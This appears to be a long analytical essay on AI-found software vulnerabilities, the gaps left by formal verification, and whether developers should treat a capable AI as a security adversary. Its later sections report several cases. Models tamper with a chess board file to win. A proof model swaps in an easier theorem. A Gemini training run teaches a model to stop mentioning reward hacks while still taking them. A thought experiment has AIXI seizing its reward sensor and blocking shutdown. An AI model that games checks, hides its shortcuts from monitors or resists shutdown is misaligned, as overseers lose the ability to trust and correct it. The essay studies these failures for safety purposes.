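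3. The harness runs the test case, so that the model can drop a theory that doesn't hold up.
4. Engineers and other software remove duplicates, judge how serious each confirmed bug is, and fix it.

Many copies run at once, each searching a different file. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an earlier collaboration with Anthropic using the model Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla then received an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that this model identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

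Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of these. Apart from the 271, Mozilla's staff found another 111. They found about a third of those with Mythos Preview, a third with other models, and a third with other methods such as fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs.

Some of the flaws were very old, including one that had been in the code for 20 years, in a component that transforms XML documents. Another involved HTML tables. A table cell with a "rowspan" of zero stretches down to the last row, and Firefox stored the cell's height in a 16-bit field, which can't hold a number above 65,535. A cell that spanned more rows than that overflowed the field. Fuzzers, which test programs with random inputs, had missed this for years, although the test case was tiny.

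Mozilla usually rates a bug by the kind of crash it causes, without building a working attack, and most attackers would need to combine several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of defense. These numbers therefore do not show that Firefox had 180 separate routes for taking over a computer. The increase also came partly from Mozilla's improved harness and the work of more than 100 people who contributed code. Still, the model found hundreds of real flaws in a program that professionals had been attacking for many years.

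One of Mozilla's most useful observations is about attacks that failed. Objects in JavaScript inherit behavior from shared templates called prototypes, and researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes in Firefox's privileged main process. Instead of fixing each case, Mozilla froze the prototypes by default. When its engineers read the logs from the harness, they found many attempts to escape this way, though Mozilla gives no count. The frozen prototypes had blocked them all. This is an example of deep security, because the defense no longer relied on the assumption that nobody would find another way to tamper with a prototype, and it held against a searcher that did not exist when the engineers made the change.

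Google had similar success with its Chrome browser. In early 2026, a harness using Google's Gemini model found a flaw that was more than 13 years old (Google, *Stronger with every update*, 2026). An attacker who had taken over a sandboxed process could have used the flaw to trick the browser into reading files on the user's computer.

### Whether the flaws run out

Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all. It argues that attackers had an advantage because human experts could always find flaws that automated tools missed. Attackers could spend months of costly expert work finding a single flaw, while defenders had to protect the whole program. If machines can find everything that experts can, defenders can search the whole program cheaply, and attackers lose this advantage. Mozilla has not seen Mythos Preview find any flaw that an elite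 human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla also doesn't expect future models to reveal entirely new kinds of flaw, because Firefox's designers built it in modules that people can understand.

In the translated essay *Vitalik*, Buterin (2026) sides with Mozilla. He expects a difficult transition, then a balance that favors defenders more than the old one did.

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) starts from AISI's test of Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, in which each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. The models kept making progress as their token budgets grew, with no sign of diminishing returns. If this continues, defenders will have to use more tokens to find flaws than attackers will use to exploit them. The paper compares this to proof of work in Bitcoin and similar currencies, in which computers compete to find a number whose hash meets a certain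 condition, and whoever has more computing power wins more often.

The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, thinks this comparison is wrong. Someone who keeps trying numbers will eventually find a suitable hash, because suitable numbers exist and each try might find one. But a program has a limited number of meaningfully different states, and a model can produce only a limited number of useful ideas about them. After enough runs, it mostly repeats itself, and from then on its intelligence limits the search. His example is a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that he says a weaker model can't find however often it runs.

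The AISI result is weak evidence for the spending view. AISI measured how far models got through a network with a vulnerable route planted in it, so models given longer runs still had something to find. It did not test whether a program has any flaws left to find after defenders have searched it and fixed what they found.

Mozilla's evidence also has a gap, because its experts could recognize the flaws that the model found as the kind a person might find, but they could not assess flaws that neither people nor the model can find yet. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography that specialists had studied for years. These were flaws in mathematics, not browser code, but they make it harder to assume that good human review has left only familiar kinds of mistake.

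A program has a finite number of flaws at any moment, but programmers also keep adding new ones. Suppose they add 20 flaws a month, and each month defenders find and fix a tenth of all the flaws present. The total settles at about 200, because a tenth of 200 is the 20 added each month. If better tools let defenders find and fix half of the flaws each month, it settles at 40. If programmers then use AI to write three times as much code with the same flaw rate, it rises to 120. Mozilla itself warns in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, and then flaws might multiply faster than anyone finds them.

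Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders will lose a race to find flaws because they must find them all, while an attacker needs only one good one. Galois works on mathematical proofs that software is correct and offers them as the alternative, so it benefits if readers accept this argument. The argument is strongest when flaws are plentiful. When few remain, finding even one takes a lot of effort, and an attacker on Firefox normally needs several that work together.

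Defenders also have a head start if they search new code for flaws before releasing it, as Mozilla plans to do, but they lose it if they can't fix those flaws quickly enough. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), security fixes take up 27 percent of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10 percent a year earlier. Users then have to install the fixes, and some devices never receive any, so every flaw that a later model discovers stays open on those devices.

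### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The number of flaws found can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect a surge when better tools arrive. In November, Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, passed on a social-media comment that 3 percent of all critical software flaws ever recorded had turned up in the previous month. Even if this is right, we still wouldn't know how many are left. Counting rules also change. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group many internally discovered memory bugs under one public identifier and now publishes a separate advisory for each.

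A better method is to compare what two independent searches find, as biologists do when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch another batch and see how many have marks. If two teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws in the same code, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose each team finds 40 flaws.

| Flaws both teams found | Estimated total | Found by at least one team | Estimated still hidden |
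|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (60%) | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| 10 (25%) | 160 | 70 | 90 |

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two automated searches that Google runs on new code in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer, and BigSleep uses a language model. From April to September 2026, Fuzzilli produced 178 vulnerability reports and BigSleep produced 95. After Groß removed duplicates and reports that led to no fix, BigSleep was slightly ahead, with 45 vulnerabilities to 37.

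The overlap between them was 25 percent by one method, which tends to underestimate it, and about 60 percent in separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. The table suggests that this difference is large enough to change the answer. The formula also assumes that if one tool finds a flaw, the other is no more or less likely to find it. The estimate is too low if both tools catch the same easy flaws, and it may be too high if each specializes in a different kind, as Groß's results suggest. Comparing today's tools also can't show how many flaws neither of them can find.

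Researchers could get stronger evidence by freezing one version of a program and searching it repeatedly with the same model until new flaws almost stop appearing. They could then fix those flaws and give the repaired version to a better model. If the first model kept finding new flaws however much they spent, that would support the proof-of-work view. If it almost stopped finding them but the better model found many more, antirez would be right that intelligence sets the limit. If Mozilla is right, each new generation of models will find fewer serious flaws, until there are almost none.

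The Firefox figures look a little like this experiment. Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws, and Mythos Preview then found 271. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) adds 81 from a later OpenAI model. But the code, the harness and the amount of searching all changed between these efforts, so the drop from 271 to 81 could have several causes. The jump from 22 to 271 fits antirez's view best, though more searching may explain part of it. None of the three numbers shows that Firefox is close to running out of flaws.

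If Mozilla is right, the 15- and 20-year-old bugs should become rare, and most newly found flaws should be in recently written code. The flaws that attackers find matter even more. Investigators sometimes catch criminals or spies using a flaw that the software's maker did not know about. If such flaws keep turning up in old code that several good models have already searched, defenders have not found everything, however many bugs they have fixed.

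## Using mathematical proof and finding where it stops

Galois offers formal verification as an alternative to an endless search for flaws. Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. The proof covers every input, including the inputs to Coral's one-kilobyte program that no tester would ever reach.

### Program, specification, proof and checker

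A program can find the largest number in a list by storing the first number, going through the others one at a time, and replacing the stored number whenever it finds a larger one.

The specification states what the answer must be, not how to find it. Computer Things, a programming newsletter, gives a definition with two parts. If the list is L and the answer is m, then:

- m is in L, and
- every number y in L satisfies y ≤ m.

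Without the first part, a program could pass by always returning an enormous number, and without the second, by returning whatever number came first.

After the program reads the first number, the number it remembers is the largest so far because it has read only one. Now suppose it remembers the largest of the first k numbers. If the next number is larger, the program switches to it, and otherwise it keeps the old one. Either way, it now remembers the largest of the first k + 1 numbers. Repeating this argument proves that the program works for a list of any length.

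A person might accept that paragraph, but a checker such as Lean or F* accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In Lean, a fairly small program called the kernel does the final check, so an AI can suggest a proof without anyone having to trust the AI.

The finished theorem is that for every list with at least one number, the program's answer meets both parts of the specification. The user still has to suppose several other things:

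- Nobody gives the program an empty list.
- The compiler translates the program correctly, and the processor runs it correctly.
- The kernel has no bug that lets it accept a false proof.
- The user wanted the largest number, and doesn't mind how long the program takes to find it.

This is a safety story of the kind Coral asked for, and the checker enforces part of it. If the proof needs the list to contain a number, the author has to state that condition or the checker rejects the proof. But the checker can't force anyone to write down that they trust the compiler. The verification boundary is the line between what people have proved about a system and what they trust without proof. Three cases from 2026 show how easily users can misjudge where that line is.

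### A crash beside the proof

Ten AI agents, working on their own, wrote and proved lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that for any data smaller than one gigabyte, and any compression setting,

decompress(compress(data, setting)) = data.

This theorem is short enough for a reader to judge. It rules out any file coming back changed, but a program that returned every file as it was, without compressing it, would also satisfy it. It also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor made, and an attacker would send a different kind. The agents proved other theorems about the compression format, so the library as a whole may not have these gaps.

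*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break a verified program. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI model Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 attack files based on known weaknesses in zlib. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two problems outside it.

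The first was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. A ZIP file states how much compressed data it contains, and a 156-byte file can falsely claim 2^64 − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records:

24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23.

That is too large for 64 bits, so the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime allocates 23 bytes and then lets the program read far more than that into them. Every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had this bug, and a fix was pending when the blogger wrote.

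The second problem was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads ZIP headers and which no proof covered. The parser tried to allocate as much memory as the header specified, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes crashed the program. The ordinary unzip program first checks the listed size against the file's real size.

The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the proofs only partly explain it. Lean prevents most memory errors even in code that has no proofs. The fuzzers also tested for crashes and memory errors, so they could easily have missed a file that came back changed, which is the error the theorem rules out.

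### A proof that left out the broken case

SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a short cryptographic receipt that lets others confirm the result without rerunning the program. It emulates a processor with the open RISC-V design and has a circuit for each instruction, which is a set of equations that a step must satisfy before the system issues a receipt. In October 2025, Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* announced that the company and Nethermind, a security firm, had verified all the core circuits, which covered 62 instructions.

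*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes a fault in SP1's circuit for JALR, a RISC-V instruction that makes a program jump to an address. To get the address, the processor adds two numbers and then sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero. SP1's circuit skipped the second step but required the address to be a multiple of four. If the sum is 1,001, a real RISC-V processor jumps to 1,000, which is a multiple of four. SP1 tried to use 1,001 and crashed.

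The theorem about JALR was true, but it applied only when the unadjusted sum was a multiple of four, so it did not cover 1,001 or any other sum that the circuit wrongly rejected. The standard RISC-V test suite, which compares a processor with the official model, exposed the fault. SP1 passed 62 of the suite's 64 tests. One failure involved an instruction that SP1 had never implemented, and the other involved JALR.

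According to a comment in the proof code, a later version would derive the condition from the circuit instead of assuming it. That would have removed the assumption but not the bug. Succinct and Nethermind had set out to prove only soundness, which means that any step the circuit accepts is correct. A sound circuit can still reject legal steps. To rule that out, they would have had to prove completeness, which means that SP1 can produce a receipt for every legal step. zkSecurity, a company that audits such systems, notes that verification of them has mostly concerned soundness so far. Starting with soundness is sensible because a false receipt could let someone steal money, while a rejected step only stops the service. Compilers almost never produce the jumps that SP1 rejected, and Succinct fixed the circuit in its next release.

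Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list every theorem in the project and judge whether its assumptions were reasonable. By Gunton's final count, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs. The other eleven were:

- three instructions with no theorem at all
- six that load data from memory, whose proofs depended on steps marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof (four of the six also described loading one byte instead of two or four)
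- a comparison instruction whose theorem required the same value to be both 0 and 1
- JALR.

The comparison theorem was vacuous because no input can meet both of its conditions, so Lean accepted a proof that established nothing about the circuit. The cause was a copying mistake. Once somebody corrected it, the intended theorem was easy to prove, and it proved that the circuit had been correct.

### "Verification Theatre" and the reply

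*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that verification missed in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which sells security audits, so he has a commercial interest in finding such bugs, but anyone can check most of his claims against the public code.

Nine of the vulnerabilities were in code that nobody had proved correct. One involved the nonce, a number that an encryption program must never use twice with the same key. According to RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), hpke-rs derived the nonce from a 32-bit counter, which returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. Reusing a nonce can reveal messages or let an attacker forge them. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

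Another bug was in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures, one of the new post-quantum standards. With one choice of settings, the standard requires a signature to be rejected if any number in a certain part of it reaches 130,994. libcrux used a limit of 262,066, but the format can't represent a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports that the developers fixed this in March.

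The other four were inside the verification boundary, in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes three in ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key:

1. The specification of decompression used the wrong constant for rounding. To round a division by N to the nearest whole number, a program adds N/2 first. Decompression divides by 2^d, where d is the number of bits in the compressed value, but the specification added 1,664, which is right for dividing by 3,329. With d = 4, zero decompressed to 1,664 / 16 = 104 instead of 0.
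2. The specification of encryption added polynomials written in two different forms, without first converting one to the form of the other.
3. A supporting theorem stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit in one bit. The checker would have rejected its proof, but the project's default settings skipped slow proofs. The project's documentation still listed the module as fully verified.

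The fourth was in the proofs for ML-DSA, which defined multiplication as the first number times itself, ignoring the second, so 3 times 5 was 9. The developers had also described ordinary multiplication in axioms, which a checker accepts without proof. These axioms contradicted the definition, but a setting hid the definition from the automated prover.

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen on February 12, a week after the first disclosures. He argued that verified libraries still have bugs, usually in the surrounding unproved code, and that users must also trust the compiler and the proof tools. He pointed to HACL*, an older library with 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in its specifications, but users more often found bugs in about 1,800 lines of supporting C. He wrote of libcrux,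 "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software published the three ML-KEM findings the same day.

Bhargavan's sentence is still defensible if "verified code" means the program that runs, because none of the four mistakes made that program compute anything wrongly. The engineer bshastry also reports, in *cross checking post quantum kem part 2*, about ten million runs cross-checking libcrux against other implementations without a disagreement. But the developers could not credit the proofs for this. If the specification is wrong and the checker skips the proof, only careful programming and testing can keep the code right.

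Bhargavan also wrote that the developers accept a change only after all the code passes verification. But Symbolic Software searched the repository and found nowhere that anyone had turned on the slow proofs. Symbolic Software has the better evidence on this point. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* quotes Bhargavan as later telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but judged that Amazon managed them differently, by documenting what the proofs cover and running the proofs automatically.

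### How a reviewer finds each kind of gap

Nine of Kobeissi's thirteen vulnerabilities came from unproved parts, which are the easiest gap to find. A reviewer can list the files the program needs and see which ones the checker processed. A text search finds "sorry" in Lean and "admit" in F*, which mark missing proofs. The build settings show which modules the checker accepts without checking. In libcrux's ML-DSA, the list of modules to verify included 27 low-level modules but omitted key generation and the main code for signing and signature verification.

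A reviewer can find a wrong specification by running it on small inputs and comparing the answers with the published standard. For ML-KEM, decompressing zero would have been enough to reveal the error. A reviewer can also change the program on purpose. If the proof still passes, the specification does not cover whatever changed. Ji automated this method in a University of Waterloo thesis and confirmed 13 blind spots in one verified project and 21 in another.

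Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and a reviewer can try each one on an example, such as 3 times 5. The SP1 proofs have four axioms. One is that an optional memory-protection feature is off, so the guarantee does not cover anyone who turns it on. The reviewer should also look for an ordinary input that meets all of a theorem's conditions at once. No such input existed for SP1's comparison instruction.

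Faults in the tools are harder to notice, because the checker may be examining a translation of the program. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) studied hax, which translates libcrux's Rust code into F*. In the translated model, a sum that grows too large stops the program, but in the released program it can silently wrap around. The translation also relies on 113 operations whose behavior its developers stated as axioms, without proof. A reviewer can run the model and the compiled program on the same inputs and compare the results. Buterin cites a verified compiler that sometimes printed "and" instead of the instruction "nand". Researchers found the mistake by compiling random programs.

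Hardware can leak secrets even when its outputs are correct. Someone who measures a chip's power use over many encryptions may be able to work out the key. Researchers have proved programs secure against an attacker who can observe a limited number of points in a circuit, but a real chip may also reveal how a value changed from one moment to the next. A reviewer should ask what the attacker can observe under the theorem's assumptions. If it is only inputs and outputs, someone has to measure the device. Bhargavan says Cryspen does not prove its compiled code free of such leaks, because a compiler can undo the programmer's precautions. Proofs can cover some leaks, though. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes an assembly program proved to follow its specification and resist timing attacks.

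### What a proof compares

These failures fit a more general argument in Buterin's May 2026 essay, *A shallow dive into formal verification*. When people call a program correct, they mean that it does what its developer intended, but a checker can compare the program only with what someone wrote down. In Buterin's view, tests, data types and proofs are all ways for a programmer to state the same intention several times in different forms and have the computer check that the statements agree.

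His example is a short program for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The programmer states what the program should do in three ways: a formula, a declaration that inputs and outputs are whole numbers, and a list of the first ten correct answers. A mistake in one will probably conflict with the others. A specification adds a fourth statement, which can cover every input instead of just ten.

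This works best when the statements come from different people or different ways of thinking. The RISC-V tests caught the JALR bug because their authors had written down what the instruction should do without looking at SP1. Buterin admits that ten versions of Ethereum's software could be provably equivalent and all contain the same fatal flaw, though he thinks this is less likely than a flaw in some version today.

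The statements can also agree because everyone forgot the same thing. Buterin recalls an encryption method that Michael Rabin published in 1979. It turns a message m into m² mod n, the remainder when m² is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Rabin proved that anyone who can reliably undo this can also find the primes. That sounds reassuring, but suppose an attacker can persuade Alice, who knows the primes, to decrypt a number for them. The attacker picks m, sends m² mod n, and receives a square root r. Because m² and r² leave the same remainder,

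(m − r)(m + r) is a multiple of n.

A typical square has four roots, and half the time r is neither m nor −m. In that case m − r shares exactly one prime with n, and the attacker can find that prime quickly. Rabin's proof was correct, but it didn't cover an attacker who could ask for decryptions, and the property he had proved made that attack work.

The gap between intention and specification is sometimes small. lean-zip's theorem takes one line, and most people would want it to be true. Buterin expects proof to be most useful where the goal is much simpler than the program, as in the cryptographic part of systems like SP1. The goal there is roughly that nobody can make a valid receipt for a false result. For a whole web browser, the specification might be as long and as full of mistakes as the code.

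### Cheaper proofs for critical code

Checkable proofs have existed for nearly 60 years, but few programmers use them because they take so much work. For HACL*, researchers and doctoral students spent many years writing 245,000 lines of F* to produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly.

Buterin and Galois both think AI changes this. An AI can work on a proof for hours without supervision, since the checker rejects every wrong attempt. A person then needs to read only the final theorem and its assumptions. The AI could even write fast, unreadable machine-level code, together with a proof that it matches a slower version people can understand. Ten agents wrote lean-zip, which shows that this is possible for a useful library. Cryspen has since released a version of hax with a new Lean translator and applied it, with AI's help, to a standard hash function.

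Someone still has to check the final theorem. Buterin once asked a model called Leanstral for a proof, and it replaced the theorem with an easier one. The checker accepted the proof because the easier theorem was true. It is safer for a person to write the theorem in a file that the AI can't change. Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, also recommends simpler programming languages, whose rules take a few pages to describe instead of tens of thousands, so that ordinary readers can compare the definitions with what they know.

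*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists three obstacles to wider use: missing tools, cost, and the insecurity that remains after a proof. AI lowers the cost and may help people build the tools, but it does much less about the remaining insecurity. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* estimates that about 80 percent of one year's cryptocurrency losses began with things like stolen keys and deceived employees, which no proof about code would have prevented. Nethermind sells verification and so has a reason to understate this figure, which makes the estimate somewhat more credible.

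The case for proof is strongest where the code is small, the goal is easy to state, and nobody can reverse a loss. The part of the payment company's software that enforces the $4 million cap meets all three conditions. Its specification could be one sentence: no sequence of requests moves more than $4 million without the delay and the approvals. When proof was more expensive, the company might have settled for testing and review. If an AI can produce the proof in a few days, most of the work left for people is to check the specification and the assumptions behind it.

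### Reading a claim that something is "formally verified"

1. **What exactly is the theorem?** Put it into plain words. "Correct" may mean only that the system never accepts a wrong step, not that it accepts every right one.
2. **Which version does it cover?** Gunton found no record of which version of SP1 the proofs described. A proof about last year's code may not hold for today's.
3. **How much of the program is inside the boundary?** Look for the parts that handle files and messages from strangers, since attackers will start there.
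4. **What conditions does the theorem require?** Check that real inputs meet them, and that an attacker can't supply one that doesn't.
5. **Which axioms and unfinished proofs does it depend on?** Someone should be able to give a reason for believing each one.
6. **Who checked the specification?** It should pass the published standard's own examples, and somebody other than its author should have read it.
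7. **Does the checker run on everything after every change?** Ask to see the settings, because documentation can be out of date.
8. **What lies between the proof and the machine?** The answer should name the translator, the compiler, the runtime and the processor.
9. **What can the attacker observe?** If the theorem leaves out timing and power use, the proof does not protect against someone who measures them.
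10. **What testing did people do as well?** In both lean-zip and SP1, testing found what the proofs had left out.

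## Applying the approach to AI that could become the adversary

Proving a program correct requires first writing down what it should do, and nobody can do this in full for a modern AI model. Developers instead train the model with software that adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its answers score well, and they can't tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. When an email agent obeys a planted instruction, the adversary is the person who planted it, but a more capable AI could itself become the adversary and look for gaps in its own developers' defenses.

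Developers can try to build an AI that never becomes an adversary or try to defend against one that has. Yudkowsky considers preventing an adversary far more promising, but his critics doubt that this work has much in common with computer security.

### An agent that wants only its reward

Yudkowsky's main example is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general-purpose agent. No real computer could run it. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program n bits long a weight of 2^(−n), so shorter programs count more. AIXI then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. The reward is a number that arrives through a sensor. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control this number and use it to train the agent.

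Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking the sensor away from its creators. Some invented numbers show when it would try. Suppose the creators will run AIXI for another 1,000 days and give it one unit of reward on 90 percent of them, for a total of 900. If it seized the sensor and kept people away from the off switch, it could collect a unit every day for 100,000 days. If p is the chance that this works, and failure earns nothing, AIXI will try when

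p × 100,000 > 900, or p > 0.9 percent.

While p is 0.1 percent, AIXI does what its creators want, and they could watch it for years without seeing anything wrong. If better tools raise p to 2 percent, AIXI attacks its creators. Its goal has not changed, and no part of it has malfunctioned.

Because Hutter had defined AIXI exactly, people could check Hay's argument against the definition. Vaguer proposals are harder to check, but Yudkowsky thinks they fail in the same way. He recalls Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, suggesting that an AI would do science and make art if its goal was to get better at compressing what it senses. Such an AI could score much higher on that goal by building gadgets that encrypt endless strings of zeros and later reveal the key. The encrypted strings look random, so they don't compress until the key appears, and then they shrink to almost nothing. Schmidhuber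 had looked for behavior he would like that raised the score, but apparently not for the behavior that raised it most.

Real models sometimes do this on a small scale. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told AI models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game, but in 88 percent of its runs it tampered with the system, for example by editing the file that stored the board. An older model, o1-preview, tried something similar in 36 percent of 123 runs. The experiment shows that a model can find a route to its goal that nobody meant to leave open, but the rates don't measure how often models cheat at ordinary work, because Palisade set an impossible task and left the file within reach.

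### Waiting for a yes

In the dialogue that MIRI published, Yudkowsky recalls discussing an AI that improves itself overnight, unsupervised. He had suggested measuring the improvement and, if it passed a set amount, suspending the AI until a programmer had checked it. The other person thought an AI was unlikely to improve that fast. Yudkowsky answered that designers shouldn't have to guess how fast it would improve, because they could write a system that was safe at any speed.

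A stop button works only if the operator presses it before the harm is done. If an agent takes 20 actions a second and its operator needs five minutes to notice a problem and react, the agent takes 6,000 actions first. If the agent must wait for approval before using a new ability, as an allow-list requires, its speed no longer matters, and an operator who doesn't respond only delays the work. The designer must still assume that the system measures the agent's abilities correctly, that the agent can't get around the pause, and that the operator understands what they are approving.

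Amber finds it unreasonable to worry about an AI that gains enormous power in a millisecond. Coral replies that if such an AI would hurt people, its designers have built something that is in a sense already trying to hurt people and lacks only the ability. Nobody should run a search that will do harm if it finds something, even if they expect it to find nothing. Yudkowsky turns this into a test of whether the AI would hurt us if it knew everything and could do anything. AIXI fails this test even while p is 0.1 percent and it is behaving perfectly.

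The test is useful as a design goal because a design that passes it doesn't depend on the AI staying weak. It is much less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, because few people would trust even themselves to pass it, and nobody can observe what a trained model would do with unlimited power.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the case for general readers by comparing AI to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Engineers can't retrieve a probe to repair it, and a chain reaction can grow faster than operators can respond. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would combine these difficulties with one from computer security, where an adversary searches for the rare inputs that cause a failure. They most emphasize the gap between testing an AI while it is too weak to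 take over and relying on it once it is strong enough. In the AIXI example, this is the gap between a p of 0.1 percent and a p of 2 percent.

### Whether training is an adversary

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5 percent, replied to Yudkowsky in 2023 that training an AI is not much like computer security. If a security measure blocks 99 percent of new attacks, attackers adapt, and it soon blocks almost none. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time, the training algorithm won't change itself to defeat the method next time. Pope agreed that users try to trick finished models into breaking their rules, but said the models themselves were not looking for such tricks.

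Pope also thought that complete resistance to attack was too high a standard. Torture or starvation could drive almost anyone to act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. Whether a person avoids such situations matters more, and an AI could likewise avoid inputs that would corrupt it. Pope observed that most fields, including child-rearing, do well without security mindset.

This last argument is the weakest. Few people need the methods of space engineers, but AI developers may be among them. Pope also warned against applying intuitions from other fields to machine learning, which he considered very strange, and that warning covers intuitions from child-rearing as much as those from security.

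The argument about 99 percent is better, but it depends on what the 99 percent measures. Suppose 99 of every 100 training runs produce an AI with good values. As Pope says, nothing in training makes that rate fall, although a developer still needs some way to recognize the bad AI. Suppose instead that a single AI behaves well in 99 percent of situations. If it makes 1,000 important decisions a day, about 10 will be bad. The 99 percent is then like a filter's score against prompt injection, because anyone who wants a bad decision can look for the situations that produce one.

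One reply to Pope was that training is a search for a model that scores well, and the choice of score and examples determines what it finds. That model may have intentions even though the training algorithm has none. A safety method might also work only because the model can't yet think about it. On this view, developers need security mindset when they choose what to reward. Pope answered that training had become much better at finding what developers mean. For example, language models trained on more text are more likely than less trained ones to learn real rules of grammar from a few examples instead of accidental shortcuts.

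Pope and Yudkowsky disagree less than they appear to. Pope accepted that an AI with bad goals would be an adversary and that security mindset would then be appropriate, and Yudkowsky agrees that developers should avoid creating one. They disagree about how often ordinary training would produce such an AI. Pope is right that training involves no intent to harm anyone, but optimization pressure could produce an adversarial AI without that intent.

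### What a penalty selected for

An accident at Google shows this pressure. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble such as reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. For instance, a model might rewrite the tests so that its broken program passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

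According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), hacking-related words in the model's reasoning became 61 percent less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of its hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

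If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to

126 × 0.364 ≈ 46.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer signs of cheating while the number of hidden hacks roughly quadrupled.

The model could avoid the penalty by giving up a hack or by not writing about it. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so it could reinforce silence without anyone intending to deceive. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the change in how often the model mentioned hacks, but it comes from one small run that wasn't part of training any production model.

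Pope could point out that Google's engineers could hide the reasoning from the grader, and nothing in the training process searched for a way around this, as an attacker would have. But the run also supports the reply to Pope. Penalizing visible cheating is ordinary paranoia, and it works only if a model that stops mentioning shortcuts has also stopped taking them. In this run, the model stopped mentioning shortcuts but kept taking them, and the penalty damaged the evidence that could have revealed the problem. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

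Other developers have made the same mistake. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists errors that Anthropic disclosed in August, including exposing models' reasoning to grading "quite a lot" and training directly on misaligned behavior while producing a model.

Researchers may be able to replace some of this argument with measurement. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for determining which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it in several kinds of reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that Google was using. If the framework works on large models, developers could check whether a particular reward favors concealment before they rely on the trained model, which would also test Pope's optimism for that training method.

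### Asking for a demonstration

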